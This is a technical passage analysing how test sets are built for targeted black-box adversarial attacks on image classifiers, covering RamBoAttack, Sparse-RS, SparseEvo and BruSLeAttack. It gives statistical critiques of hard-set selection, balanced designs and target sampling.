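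Chen and colleagues also tried plain white, blue, green, yellow and pink images. These worked in almost every untargeted attack but in almost no targeted ones, because a plain colour contains hardly any evidence of the target class.

Another test compared starting images from ImageNet with 100 images collected from the internet. The attack succeeded every time with both. With the internet images, the average patch was larger on ResNet-152 (25.6% of the image, versus 24.1% with ImageNet images) but smaller on a vision transformer (26.3% versus 29.8%). Differences of this size could easily be chance, given about 100 images per group and a spread of 19 points across images. The image source is unlikely to have a large effect, but the test could have missed a small one.

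### Choosing the best starting image from a pool

An attacker with several images of the target class could try them all and keep the best result. In Vo and colleagues' general protocol, the evaluator takes the best starting image from the pool, but they do not specify how to judge which is best or whether the selection counts towards the query budget.

Selecting the best of several starting images can greatly increase the reported success rate. Suppose the final distortion for one source image follows a normal distribution across starting images, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The best of ten random starting images then gives an average distortion of 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If success means a distortion below 0.9, the success rate rises from 37% with one random starting image to 99% with the best of ten, even though the attack itself is no better.

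The number of extra queries depends on how the evaluator chooses the starting image. Picking the image closest to the source image takes no queries beyond checking its label. Finding the boundary from each of ten candidates takes about 100 queries, a small part of a 50,000-query budget. But these rules may not lead to the image that gives the best final result, and Vo and colleagues say there is no known way to identify a good starting image before an attack. Running the full attack from all ten would take up to 500,000 queries. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that choosing the best of several draws multiplies the number of queries, which they consider unrealistic for a real attacker.

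Trying several starting images can still be a good use of a fixed budget. In one hard case from Vo and colleagues, where the source image was a car and the target class was dog, raising the budget to 100,000 queries did not help the attacks that rely on gradient estimation. Using those queries to try a new starting image might have worked better than continuing from the same one. A fair comparison gives every attack the same total budget, so an attack that tries ten starting images with 50,000 queries has an average of 5,000 for each.

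## Exhaustive and balanced test sets in the work of Vo and colleagues

Vo and colleagues compared RamBoAttack with competing attacks on two kinds of test set. The exhaustive set pairs every CIFAR-10 test image with each of the nine wrong classes as a target. The balanced set is a much smaller sample in which every source class has the same number of images and the same number of targets. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Vo, 2023) describes the first as a way to discover hard cases and the second as a fair and reliable benchmark.

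### Where attacks fail on CIFAR-10

The exhaustive protocol runs each attack on 90,000 instances, with a budget of 50,000 queries per instance. The victim model is a small convolutional network. A hard case is a pair of source and starting images for which an attack uses up its queries without bringing the l2 distance below a threshold. The main threshold on CIFAR-10 is 0.9.

That is more than three times HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance of 0.273 on the balanced set, but it is still a small change to the picture. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an l2 distance of 0.9 spread evenly over them changes each by about 4/255. In a hard case, therefore, the attack did much worse than usual, but the altered image may still look like the original.

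The threshold also suits only one kind of victim model. When Vo and colleagues attacked a network trained on adversarial examples, RamBoAttack got within a distance of 1.0 on only about 43% of instances after 25,000 queries, compared with about 99% on the ordinary network. After that many queries, at least 57% of instances would count as hard on the defended network.

Heat maps in the RamBoAttack paper count hard cases by source and target class for the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack. All three attacks fail more often on some of the 90 class pairs than on others. The paper shows the hard case mentioned earlier, a car attacked towards "dog", beside an easier one with the target "bird" and apparently the same car.

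Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *RamBoAttack Against Deep Neural Network*, show a similar contrast on ImageNet, where a white stork is a hard case when the target is "goldfish" but not when it is "digital watch". If similar classes were always easier to reach, goldfish, also an animal, should have been the easier target. But the example uses only one source image and one starting image per target, and another photograph of a goldfish might have worked better.

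Vo and colleagues also counted hard cases at thresholds from 0.7 to 1.1. They chose a lowest threshold well above 0.3, the distance that the papers on Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack had reported after 10,000 queries. The second column below compares RamBoAttack's hard cases with those of these two attacks. The third column is calculated from the second.

| Threshold | RamBoAttack's hard cases, relative to a rival's | Share of a rival's hard cases that RamBoAttack must solve |
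|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 1/2 | At least about 50% |
| 0.8 | About 1/5 | At least about 80% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | About 1/10 | At least about 90% |

The third column holds because the cases on which both attacks fail cannot outnumber the cases on which RamBoAttack fails. If RamBoAttack has a tenth as many hard cases as HopSkipJumpAttack, at most a tenth of HopSkipJumpAttack's hard cases can also be hard for RamBoAttack.

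The ratios also imply that at least four fifths of RamBoAttack's hard cases at a threshold of 0.7 are near misses, ending at a distance below 0.9. At 0.7, RamBoAttack has half as many hard cases as a rival. Its count at 0.9 is at most a tenth of the rival's count at 0.7, because raising the threshold cannot increase the rival's count.

However, a ratio does not show the size of the gap in success rates. Ten times fewer hard cases could mean a fall from 10% of instances to 1%, or from 0.1% to 0.01%. The results on the balanced set give a better idea of the scale because they include means and standard deviations.

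The exhaustive experiment took 627 of the study's 1,826 hours of computing on two graphics cards. Experiments on the balanced sets took 414 hours. The balanced CIFAR-10 set has 1% as many instances as the exhaustive one, so it should have needed only about six of those hours, and ImageNet probably accounts for most of the rest. At that rate, attacking one ImageNet image per class towards all 999 wrong classes would take more than 40 years on the same hardware.

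### Hard sets and selection

From the CIFAR-10 results, Vo and colleagues put together several smaller sets for detailed comparison:

| Set | Attack instances | Rule for inclusion after 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hard set A | 400 | The Boundary Attack ended at 0.9 or more |
| Hard set B | 400 | Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack ended at 0.9 or more |
| Non-hard set C | 400 | All three rivals ended at 0.6 or less |
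| Hard set D | 115 | RamBoAttack ended at 0.9 or more |

Vo and colleagues also use an ImageNet hard set of 120 instances, on which Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack ended with a distortion of 15 or more, and a non-hard set of 120, on which the distortion ended at 7 or less.

RamBoAttack reached clearly lower distances than the Boundary Attack on set A, and than Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack on set B. On set B, its success rate was similar to theirs at very low query budgets but higher above about 10,000 queries, around the point where it switches to changing blocks of pixels. This timing is consistent with the other two attacks having got stuck.

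The size of RamBoAttack's advantage on sets A and B is hard to interpret because selection favours it, as it did in the starting-image experiment. A rival scores zero at 0.9 on its own hard set, so any attack that occasionally succeeds there will beat it, even one that is no better overall.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Attacks X and Y are equally good. On 2% of instances each has an 80% chance of failing, and on the other 98% each has a 2% chance, independently of the other. X fails on

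0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.56%

of instances. Only 45% of those failures come from the difficult group, and the rest are bad luck. Y succeeds on 63% of X's failures, while X has a score of zero. If X ran again with a new random seed, it would also succeed on 63% of them. This is regression to the mean: a set chosen for extreme results contains some that were extreme by chance, and they look more ordinary on a second attempt.

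This inflates the published gap more if the rivals' curves come from the runs that selected the cases than if they come from new runs. In new runs, the rivals would also have a chance to do better on cases where they had been unlucky. Some bias would remain, because the set would still contain the class pairs and starting images that suit those attacks worst.

The counts over all 90,000 instances avoid this problem because they apply the same rule to every attack. They already imply that, at a threshold of 0.9, RamBoAttack solves at least about 90% of the cases that are hard for Sign-OPT or HopSkipJumpAttack. Set B shows how quickly RamBoAttack solves them and how far the distance falls, but adds little to the evidence that it fails less often.

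### What the set of RamBoAttack's own failures adds

Vo and colleagues built set D to test whether the cases that defeat RamBoAttack are easy for other attacks. The selection now works against RamBoAttack, whose success rate is zero at a threshold of 0.9 with 50,000 queries. It still had lower mean and median distances than its rivals, and higher success rates at 25,000 and 50,000 queries. The difference was largest when the threshold for success was above 1.0, which again suggests that RamBoAttack narrowly missed while the others ended much further away.

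This is a good answer to the strongest version of the objection. If the attacks were equally good and failed independently, the rivals should have done much better than RamBoAttack on set D, as Y did on X's failures, but they did worse.

But the attacks do not fail independently, because RamBoAttack begins by running HopSkipJumpAttack or Sign-OPT. Its block stage then accepts only changes that bring the image closer to the source, so when RamBoAttack ends far from the source, its first stage has usually got stuck too. Set D therefore contains many cases that were likely to be difficult for at least one of these two attacks, and is less biased against RamBoAttack than it first appears. The comparison with the Boundary Attack is more informative, because RamBoAttack does not use that attack.

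Set C provides another check because it contains only cases on which the rival attacks had done well. This selection favours them, but RamBoAttack still performed about as well as they did. On the ImageNet non-hard set, RamBoAttack had higher success rates than its rivals. Set D has no ImageNet counterpart.

Together these checks make it unlikely that selection alone explains RamBoAttack's lead, but they do not correct the size of the lead on sets A and B. It would be fairer to build the hard set from every instance on which at least one of the compared attacks fails, then score all the attacks on it in new runs with new random seeds. Another option is to count the instances on which only one attack fails. If the rival alone fails on 900 of 90,000 instances and the new attack alone fails on 50, the difference in success rates is (900 − 50)/90,000, or 0.94 percentage points, regardless of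 how many instances both attacks fail on.

### How the balanced design works

The balanced protocol has four steps:

1. Choose N source classes at random.
2. Choose n test images at random from each source class.
3. For each source class, choose a group of m different target classes. A class may appear in several groups.
4. Attack every image of a source class towards every target in that class's group, using a starting image from a pool for the target class.

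The total is N × n × m attack instances. On CIFAR-10, Vo and colleagues used N = 10, n = 10 and m = 9, which gives 900 instances and covers every class pair ten times. On ImageNet they used N = 200, n = 1 and m = 5, for 1,000 instances.

"Balanced" describes the source side of the test set. It does not mean that each target class appears equally often, as a small example with N = 4, n = 2 and m = 2 shows:

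| Source class | Images | Target classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | Dog, ship |
| Dog | 2 | Cat, ship |
| Airplane | 2 | Dog, ship |
| Ship | 2 | Cat, dog |

This set follows all the rules, but of its 16 attack instances, six have the target "dog", six have "ship", four have "cat" and none has "airplane". This imbalance occurs on ImageNet but cannot occur on CIFAR-10, because there m = 9 includes every wrong class and each target appears 90 times.

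Vo and colleagues released their test samples with the attack code, so later researchers can run new attacks on the same instances and compare results across papers more easily. The drawback is that all these results depend on the same draw of source classes, target classes and images.

### Results on the balanced sets

RamBoAttack has two versions, one that starts with HopSkipJumpAttack and one that starts with Sign-OPT. The CIFAR-10 results below are l2 distances, except for the last column, which gives the share of instances within a distance of 0.3.

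| Attack | Mean, 25,000 queries | Median, 25,000 | Mean, 50,000 | Standard deviation, 50,000 | Median, 50,000 | Success, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.674 | 0.499 | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.319 | 45.2% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.507 | 0.296 | 0.460 | 0.683 | 0.273 | 55.3% |
| Sign-OPT | 0.526 | 0.286 | 0.420 | 0.562 | 0.267 | 59.1% |
| RamBoAttack (HopSkipJumpAttack) | 0.336 | 0.283 | 0.300 | 0.178 | 0.260 | 59.9% |
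| RamBoAttack (Sign-OPT) | 0.363 | 0.282 | 0.306 | 0.193 | 0.261 | 60.1% |

At 50,000 queries, the medians of HopSkipJumpAttack and the RamBoAttack version built on it differ by only 5%, while their means differ by 35%. The attacks perform about equally well on a typical instance, but HopSkipJumpAttack has a minority of very bad results that the median doesn't reflect.

A rough calculation shows how large that minority is. Suppose a share q of HopSkipJumpAttack's instances get stuck at an extra distance Δ, and otherwise its results have the same mean and spread as RamBoAttack's. Then

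qΔ = 0.460 − 0.300 = 0.160

and

q(1 − q)Δ² = 0.683² − 0.178² ≈ 0.435.

Solving the two equations gives q ≈ 5.6% and Δ ≈ 2.9, so about 50 of the 900 instances would have ended at a distance of around 3.2. These figures are approximate because real failures vary more than this two-group model allows. But they explain why the medians nearly agree, since adding 5.6% of very large values moves the median only to the 53rd percentile of the remaining results.

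Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.160 in means. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.024 if all 900 instances were independent, but they are not, because each source image appears nine times. In the extreme case where all nine results for an image were identical, the standard error would triple to 0.071, and the gap would still be 2.3 standard errors.

Using the mean instead of the median can also change the ranking. At 50,000 queries the Boundary Attack has a worse median than HopSkipJumpAttack (0.319 against 0.273) but a better mean (0.399 against 0.460). It makes slower progress on typical instances but seems to fail badly less often. This reversal is less certain than RamBoAttack's lead, because the gap in means is only 2.3 standard errors before allowing for repeated images.

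The success rate at a distance limit of 0.3 also doesn't reflect most of the difference. Sign-OPT and the RamBoAttack version built on it are one percentage point apart, or nine of 900 instances, although their mean distances differ by 27%. The limit separates good results from mediocre ones, but distances of 0.4 and 4 both count as failures.

On ImageNet, the balanced set gives these results:

| Attack | Mean, 25,000 queries | Median, 25,000 | Success, 25,000 | Mean, 50,000 | Median, 50,000 | Success, 50,000 |
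|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 31.80 | 32.88 | 5.5% | 23.73 | 20.71 | 16.6% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 11.91 | 10.87 | 51.4% | 7.09 | 4.87 | 82.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 14.21 | 9.81 | 46.3% | 7.79 | 5.87 | 73.3% |
| RamBoAttack (HopSkipJumpAttack) | 11.33 | 8.62 | 53.1% | 4.80 | 3.92 | 93.1% |
| RamBoAttack (Sign-OPT) | 11.25 | 9.62 | 57.5% | 5.02 | 3.84 | 92.3% |

Here RamBoAttack's advantage at 50,000 queries extends beyond a few bad cases. The version built on HopSkipJumpAttack has a mean 32% lower and a median 20% lower than the original attack's. At 25,000 queries the two means differ by only 5%, which is about 1.6 standard errors even if the instances are treated as independent. The size of RamBoAttack's advantage therefore depends heavily on the query budget.

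Two of the ImageNet results are inconsistent with each other. The results table doesn't give the distance limit used to compute the success rates, but an attack succeeds on at least half the instances exactly when its median distance is within that limit. HopSkipJumpAttack has a success rate of 51.4% at 25,000 queries and a median of 10.87, so the limit would have to be at least 10.87. Sign-OPT has a success rate of 46.3% and a median of 9.81, so the limit would have to be below 9.81, and no single limit fits both. If the two medians were swapped, a limit of 10 would fit every row, so this may be a transcription error. Vo repeats the same numbers in his thesis.

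### Are random and next-label targets biased?

Vo and colleagues object that choosing targets at random or taking the next label can miss hard pairs and so bias a test. The results on the balanced set help to judge how much this matters.

Suppose the hard cases were as concentrated as possible, so that attacks always got stuck on five of the 90 class pairs and never on the others. Then 5.6% of instances would be hard, in line with the estimate for HopSkipJumpAttack. The next-label rule tests ten pairs. If those ten were effectively chosen at random, there would be a 55% chance that they included none of the five hard pairs. With the distances estimated above, the mean would then be 0.30. If they included one hard pair, a tenth of the test would be hard and the mean would be about 0.59. Neither result is close to the true mean of 0.46, and using more images would not change that.

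The examples in the RamBoAttack paper illustrate the problem. The next-label rule attacks cars towards "bird", the easier target, and never towards "dog".

This matters for close published comparisons. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), which introduced the predecessor of Sign-OPT, used the next-label rule to compare its attack with the Boundary Attack. On CIFAR-10 the two were about equally efficient for the first 60,000 queries, but the new attack then converged to a slightly worse result. Testing the other eighty class pairs could reverse a gap that small, as it could the Boundary Attack's close result against Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST the same paper found its attack more than four times as fast, and a change of class pairs is less likely to overturn that lead.

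With random targets, by contrast, a test of 1,000 instances in the same example would contain about 56 hard cases, with a standard deviation of about seven. Even a test of 100 instances would include at least one hard case more than 99% of the time, although the number would vary widely. A single random test can have unusually many or few hard cases, but random selection does not systematically favour easy or hard pairs.

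The balanced CIFAR-10 set gives every pair the same weight, but its 900 instances come from only 100 images. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on two quantities. Let b be the share of the variance in distance that lies between class pairs, and let r be the correlation between two results for the same image after allowing for their class pairs. Compared with 900 different images that each have one random target, the balanced set gives a more precise mean only if

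(1 − b)(1 + 8r) < 1.

If a fifth of the variance lies between pairs, r has to be below about 0.03, so a modest tendency for some images to be harder than others would make the random test more precise. The rotating version of the next-label rule described earlier has both advantages, because it would use 900 different images and give ten for each class pair.

Covering every pair also does not guarantee finding the hard images within each pair. If 10% of a pair's images are hard, a sample of ten will include none of them 35% of the time. With 1,000 images per pair, the exhaustive test can estimate a share of that size to within about one percentage point. A sample on that scale is necessary for mapping hard pairs but not for comparing averages.

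Vo and colleagues did not measure the bias they describe. They could have done so without running another attack, since the exhaustive results contain every instance the next-label rule would use. Comparing the average of those 10,000 results with the average of all 90,000 would show the rule's error for each attack. Drawing thousands of random subsets from the same results would show how often a random test of a given size ranks the attacks incorrectly.

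### Repeated targets in the ImageNet design

In his thesis, Vo distrusts one random target per image for a more specific reason, because the same easy class may come up several times. His remedy is to attack each image towards several random targets. This prevents a class from being repeated among the targets for one image, but different images can still share a target.

In the ImageNet design, each of the 200 source classes has its own group of five targets. If the draws are uniform, a particular class has a 5/999 chance of appearing in another class's group. The chance that it appears in none of 200 groups is

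(994/999)^200 ≈ 0.367.

For the 200 classes that are themselves sources, only 199 groups count, which raises the chance slightly. The expected number of different target classes is therefore about 633. The expected distribution is:

| Times a class is the target | Expected number of classes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 367 |
| 1 | 369 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 61 |
| 4 or more | 19 |

Choosing a random target independently for each of 1,000 images would leave about 368 classes untargeted, as calculated earlier. The balanced design therefore repeats targets almost as often as the random selection it replaces.

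The repeats probably don't affect an average over ImageNet much. If success rates vary between target classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the uneven counts add an error of about 0.6 points, which is small compared with the error from having only 1,000 instances. The repeats would matter more in a much smaller test, or for an attack that fails completely on a few classes.

### Using each target exactly once

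The repeats are easy to remove. To keep 200 source images with five targets each, an evaluator can shuffle all 1,000 classes, split the list into 200 groups of five and assign one group to each image. On average, one image will have its true class among its targets. The chance that no image does is about 37%, so the evaluator can reshuffle until none does, which takes fewer than three shuffles on average.

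A better design uses 1,000 source images, one from each class. The evaluator arranges the classes in a random order around a circle and gives each image the next class on the circle as its target. Every class is then a source once and a target once, and no class is its own target. Each pair of source and target classes has the same 1/999 chance of selection, so the average is unbiased. For another 1,000 instances, the evaluator takes a new image from each class and uses the class two places along the circle as its target, so no pair repeats.

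This is the next-label rule applied to a shuffled list of classes. The shuffle is essential because ImageNet's order puts related classes next to each other, so many targets would otherwise closely resemble the source.

The next table compares three designs, each with 1,000 attack instances, for the hypothetical attack used earlier. The attack's success rates have standard deviations of 10 percentage points between source classes, 20 between target classes and 15 for interactions. The table assumes an average success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.2 between the remaining errors for the same image.

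| Design | Source classes | Target classes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 images, five random targets each | 200 | About 633 | 2.1 |
| 200 images, each class a target once | 200 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 images, next class on a random circle | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

Most of the gain in precision comes from using 1,000 source images instead of 200, and removing the repeated targets barely helps by itself. The circle design uses the same number of queries as the original but is as precise as the original would be with more than twice as many attacks. Its main disadvantage is that each image has only one target, so evaluators cannot compare targets on the same image. They also cannot tell which target classes are hard, because each class is attempted only once.

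## Test sets for sparse attacks

A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, and its success rate depends on two budgets: how many pixels it may change and how many queries it may use. Papers therefore often report a curve over one or both budgets. Let p(s,t; k,Q) be the share of images of source class s that an attack turns into target class t with at most k changed pixels and Q queries. The curve is then

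ASR(k,Q) = Σ w(s,t) · p(s,t; k,Q).

The weights are the same at every point on the curve, so a test set with too many easy class pairs raises the whole curve, except where attacks succeed equally often on easy and hard pairs. In an invented example of how large the effect can be, the chance of success within Q queries is 1 − 2^(−Q/h), where h is 1,000 for easy pairs and 4,000 for hard ones.

| | Half the pairs are hard | A fifth of the pairs are hard |
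|---|---|---|
| Success with 2,000 queries | 52% | 66% |
| Success with 10,000 queries | 91% | 96% |
| Queries needed for 90% success | About 9,300 | About 5,300 |

The mix of pairs changes the success rate at 10,000 queries by only five points, but it changes the number of queries needed for 90% success by thousands. Claims that an attack needs few queries are therefore especially sensitive to the test set.

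### Images and targets in Sparse-RS

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) introduced a family of score-based attacks that randomly change a few pixels. A targeted attack keeps a change only if it makes the target class more probable. The targeted tests use ImageNet and two victim models, a VGG and a ResNet.

For targeted l0 attacks, Croce and colleagues used 500 images and gave each a random target class other than its true label. The attack could change up to 150 of an image's 50,176 pixels and use up to 100,000 queries. It succeeded on 98.2% of images for VGG and 95.6% for ResNet. It is not entirely clear from the paper whether the models classified all 500 images correctly before the attack. One caption refers to correctly classified images, and every published rate for the full set is a multiple of 0.2%, which fits a total of exactly 500.

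With 500 independent draws, we would expect about 394 different target classes, so no single class can affect the average much. For the hypothetical attack used earlier, with an average success rate of 50%, this design has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The balanced ImageNet design of 200 images with five targets each needs twice as many attacks to reach 2.1 points.

None of the competing black-box attacks succeeded more than 3% of the time in this test. CornerSearch, one of these attacks, was tested on only 100 images because it was slow, but a gap of more than 90 points doesn't depend on which images or targets were used.

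For image-specific patches, the attack replaces a 40 × 40 pixel square and optimises its position and contents separately for each image. Croce and colleagues again used 500 images with one random target each, but with 50,000 queries. Their best version, Patch-RS, succeeded on 72.7 ± 0.9% of images for VGG and 55.6 ± 1.5% for ResNet over five random seeds. They report only one figure for a version they call deterministic, which suggests that the images and targets stayed the same for every seed. If so, the ± values measure only the attack's randomness. Drawing a new set of 500 images and targets would add a standard error of about two percentage points.

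An adversarial frame changes only the border of an image. The targeted frames were three pixels wide, and the attack again had 50,000 queries. The paper does not state how many images this test used or how the target classes were chosen. Frame-RS, the version designed for frames, succeeded 65.7% of the time on VGG and 88.0% on ResNet, but a reader cannot tell which class pairs these averages cover.

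### Ten target classes for universal patches

A universal patch is a single pattern meant to make the model output the target class when placed on any image. Each target class needs its own patch, and each patch takes 100,000 steps with 30 queries per step, or three million queries. Croce and colleagues used the same ten random target classes for universal patches and universal frames. They tested each patch at 100 random positions on each of 500 images, and each frame on 5,000 images.

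The paper gives results for every class, so it is unusually useful for studying target difficulty. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds, for 50 × 50 pixel patches and frames six pixels wide.

| Target class | Patch, VGG | Patch, ResNet | Frame, VGG | Frame, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 83.4 | 44.4 | 61.8 | 81.6 |
| Lakeland terrier | 76.1 | 12.2 | 69.9 | 88.4 |
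| Polecat | 47.1 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| Waffle iron | 74.7 | 18.6 | 49.4 | 70.5 |
| Whippet | 52.7 | 35.4 | 44.5 | 51.5 |
| Digital clock | 97.0 | 92.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Colobus | 80.1 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Slug | 68.1 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 72.5 |
| Butcher shop | 44.1 | 1.0 | 83.5 | 91.6 |
| Bluetick | 85.0 | 40.9 | 65.1 | 82.0 |
| Average reported | 70.8 | 30.4 | 55.5 | 65.3 |

"Digital clock" is the easiest target in every column, but the hardest target varies. Patches targeting "colobus", a kind of monkey, succeed 80.1% of the time on VGG and 0.0% on ResNet. "Butcher shop" is nearly impossible to reach with a patch on ResNet but is the second easiest target with a frame on the same network.

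The published error figures reflect only the variation between seeds. For frames on VGG, the reported average is 55.5 ± 0.3%, but the standard deviation between the ten classes is 26 points, so the standard error for a new draw of ten targets is about 8 points. For patches on ResNet, the corresponding standard error is about 9 points. Leaving out "digital clock" would lower the ResNet patch average from 30.4% to 23.5%.

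Ten targets are also too few to separate the two best patch attacks on VGG. A version of Sparse-RS built on the older Square Attack averages 72.9%, against 70.8% for Patch-RS. But Patch-RS does better on four of the ten classes, and the standard error of the difference is about 4 points when we compare the attacks class by class.

### SparseEvo's balanced sets

SparseEvo, a decision-based attack, starts from an image of the target class and restores as many pixels of the source image as it can without losing the target label. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) tested it on balanced sets in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*. The ImageNet set follows the design described earlier, with 200 images and five random targets for each. The CIFAR-10 set is ten times the size of RamBoAttack's, with 1,000 images each attacked towards all nine wrong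 classes, for 9,000 attack instances.

The victim models classified all source images correctly, and the starting images were random images that the models also classified correctly.

On ImageNet, SparseEvo's success rate against a ResNet-50 rises from 48.5% with 10,000 queries to 99.1% with 20,000, and the median share of changed pixels falls from 5.11% to 0.76%. A test set with more hard pairs could therefore give a much lower success rate at 10,000 queries but nearly the same one at 20,000. The results table omits the pixel limit for success, but it must be below 5.11%, the median at 10,000 queries, because fewer than half the instances succeeded with that many queries.

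The competing attack, Pointwise, had a 0.0% success rate in every targeted test in that table. SparseEvo's lead is too large to be caused by the test set. Some smaller comparisons in the paper use only 100 images or 100 image pairs, but the gaps there are also very large. Even after Vo and colleagues improved Pointwise for ImageNet, its best version changed an average of 35% of pixels after 20,000 queries, compared with 1% for SparseEvo.

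### BruSLeAttack against Sparse-RS

BruSLeAttack (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) is a score-based attack with a fixed pixel limit. It takes the colours of the changed pixels from a synthetic image of random colours, so it doesn't need a starting image. It uses the results of earlier queries to decide which changed pixels to keep, whereas Sparse-RS chooses at random.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sets follow the same design as SparseEvo's. A third set contains 60,094 attack instances from STL-10, which has ten classes and larger images than CIFAR-10. Vo and colleagues say it covers all correctly classified images. The victim model classifies 83.5% of the 8,000 test images correctly, and attacking these roughly 6,677 images towards each of the nine other classes gives 60,093 instances, one fewer than the paper reports. The set covers every class pair, but the number of images per source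 class depends on how many the model classified correctly.

The following ImageNet results, in percent, are for the same ResNet-50 at two pixel limits, about 200 and 500 pixels.

| Queries | Sparse-RS, 0.4% of pixels | BruSLeAttack, 0.4% | Sparse-RS, 1.0% of pixels | BruSLeAttack, 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 69.3 | 88.6 |
| 6,000 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 82.1 | 94.2 |
| 8,000 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 89.8 | 96.8 |
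| 10,000 | 79.1 | 82.7 | 94.3 | 97.7 |

When both attacks may change 1% of pixels, the paper's text reports that BruSLeAttack leads by about 10 points between 2,000 and 6,000 queries. Its table shows a larger lead of 19.3 points at 4,000 queries and 12.1 at 6,000, which shrinks to 3.4 by 10,000.

The lead at 6,000 queries is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is at most about 1.4 points if all 1,000 instances are independent, and 3.2 points if the five results for each image are always identical. Even with the larger standard error, the lead is almost four standard errors at 6,000 queries, but it could be less than two at 10,000. Repeated targets probably matter little here, as in RamBoAttack's ImageNet set.

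Sparse-RS may be at a disadvantage at the lower query counts for another reason. It makes large changes at first and smaller ones later, on a schedule scaled to its total query budget. BruSLeAttack's schedule depends only on the number of queries already used. If the figures at 4,000 queries come from runs with a budget of 10,000, Sparse-RS was still making fairly large changes at that point and would probably have done better with a budget of 4,000. The comparison at 10,000 queries would avoid this problem.

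The synthetic image alone does not explain BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS. When Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS the colours of a synthetic image, its success rate at 4,000 queries and 1% of pixels fell from 69.3% to 67.3%. On CIFAR-10, they also started BruSLeAttack from an image of the target class instead of a synthetic one. With 500 queries, this lowered its success rate from 68.2% to 62.7% at ten pixels, but only from 98.5% to 97.2% at 40 pixels. The effect of the starting image, like that of the class pairs, therefore depends on the attack's budget.

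BruSLeAttack also leads in every reported setting on the two smaller datasets. Its lead over Sparse-RS ranges from 0.4 to 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and from 2.5 to 4.9 on STL-10. Both test sets cover all 90 class pairs, so missing pairs cannot explain these results, although Sparse-RS could still be better on some pairs.

The two attacks of Vo and colleagues give opposite robustness rankings for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. With 10,000 queries and 2% of pixels, SparseEvo left the ResNet-50 with 66.8% accuracy and the transformer with only 20%. BruSLeAttack, also with 10,000 queries but with 1% of pixels, succeeded more often on the ResNet-50 (97.7%) than on the transformer (86.8%). The SparseEvo comparison used only 100 images, but a gap of 47 points is too large to be sampling error. With 20,000 queries, SparseEvo left both models with about 2% accuracy. A ranking of models based on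 one attack and one query budget may therefore not hold for another attack or budget.

### Sparse attacks since 2025

Some newer papers still use one random target per image. Following Croce and colleagues, *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) used 500 ImageNet images to test an attack that covers parts of an image with thin coloured rectangles. With a nominal 2% of the image area and 10,000 queries, the attack's targeted success rate on a VGG-16 was 80.0%, compared with 35.4% for an earlier patch attack called IMPACT. On a ResNet-50, IMPACT did better, at 57.8% to 43.0%. Both gaps are large for 500 images, so the ranking seems to depend on the victim model.

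STROKE stops adding rectangles when the average coverage of a batch reaches the 2% setting, so some images can exceed 2%. This makes the results hard to plot against the number of changed pixels. An image's pixel budget also depends on which other images share its batch, so the attack instances are not fully independent.

Other papers reuse the older attacks as baselines. *GreedyPixel* (2025) compares its attack with BruSLeAttack at one pixel limit per dataset, ten pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, with up to 20,000 queries. A comparison at a single limit cannot show whether the attacks would rank differently at another.

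Sparse-RS beat every white-box attack in its original untargeted ImageNet tests, but those tests covered only two models and older attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that, with 50 changed pixels on ImageNet, Sparse-RS did worse than a version of the white-box attack Sparse-PGD on three of five models, by 9.8 points on one of them.

### Which comparisons share attack instances

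The table compares the targeted designs. Where targets are random, the number of distinct targets is the expected number.

| Test | Source images | Targets per image | Distinct targets | Starting or synthetic image | Pixel limit | Largest query budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, l0, ImageNet | 500 | 1 | About 394 | Neither | 150 | 100,000 |
| Sparse-RS, image-specific patches | 500 | 1 | About 394 | Neither | 40 × 40 square | 50,000 |
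| Sparse-RS, image-specific frames | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Neither | Border 3 pixels wide | 50,000 |
| Sparse-RS, universal patches | 500 | 10 | 10 | Neither | 50 × 50 square | 3 million per target |
| SparseEvo, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 | Starting image | None (attack minimises the number) | 2,000 |
| SparseEvo, ImageNet | 200 | 5 | About 633 | Starting image | None (attack minimises the number) | 20,000 |
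| BruSLeAttack, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 | Synthetic image | 10 to 40 | 500 |
| BruSLeAttack, STL-10 | About 6,677 | 9 | 10 | Synthetic image | 20 to 50 | 4,000 |
| BruSLeAttack, ImageNet | 200 | 5 | About 633 | Synthetic image | About 200 to 500 | 10,000 |
| STROKE, ImageNet | 500 | 1 | About 394 | Neither | Nominal 1% or 2% of area | 10,000 |

The safest comparisons of average performance are between BruSLeAttack and Sparse-RS on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and between BruSLeAttack and SparseEvo on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 instances in the BruSLeAttack paper. The Sparse-RS comparisons each use a single evaluation set, so both attacks are tested on the same images and targets.

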